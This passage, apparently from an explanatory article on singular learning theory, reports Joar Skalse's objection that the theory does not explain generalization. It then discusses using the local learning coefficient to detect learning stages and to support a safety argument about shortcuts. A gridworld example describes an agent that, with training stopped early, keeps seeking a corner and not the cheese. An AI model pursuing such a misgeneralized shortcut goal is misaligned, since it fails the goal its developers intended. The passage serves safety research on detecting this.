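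Joar Skalse, an AI safety researcher, raised a deeper objection in a 2023 forum post, *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, arguing that the theory doesn't explain why neural networks generalize well. Its theorems hold for a very broad class of models, including models that generalize badly. A low LLC means that many nearby weight settings do almost equally well, but the function they compute may still be complicated. One could build a model in which many weight settings give a complicated function and few give a simple one, and the theory would correctly predict a bias toward the complicated one. Explaining generalization would also require showing which functions real architectures are biased toward and why those functions suit real data.

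The LLC can still be used to detect stages despite this objection, since detection requires only that the LLC change when the network does. The objection matters more for the safety argument, which depends on dangerous shortcuts having lower LLCs than the intended behaviour in the networks people build. The best reply is to measure the LLCs of both. In the gridworld task, which has 14,520 possible states, the corner-seeking policy had an average LLC of 126, compared with 329 for the cheese-seeking one, as the safety argument requires. An agent whose training stopped too early would have kept heading for the corner.
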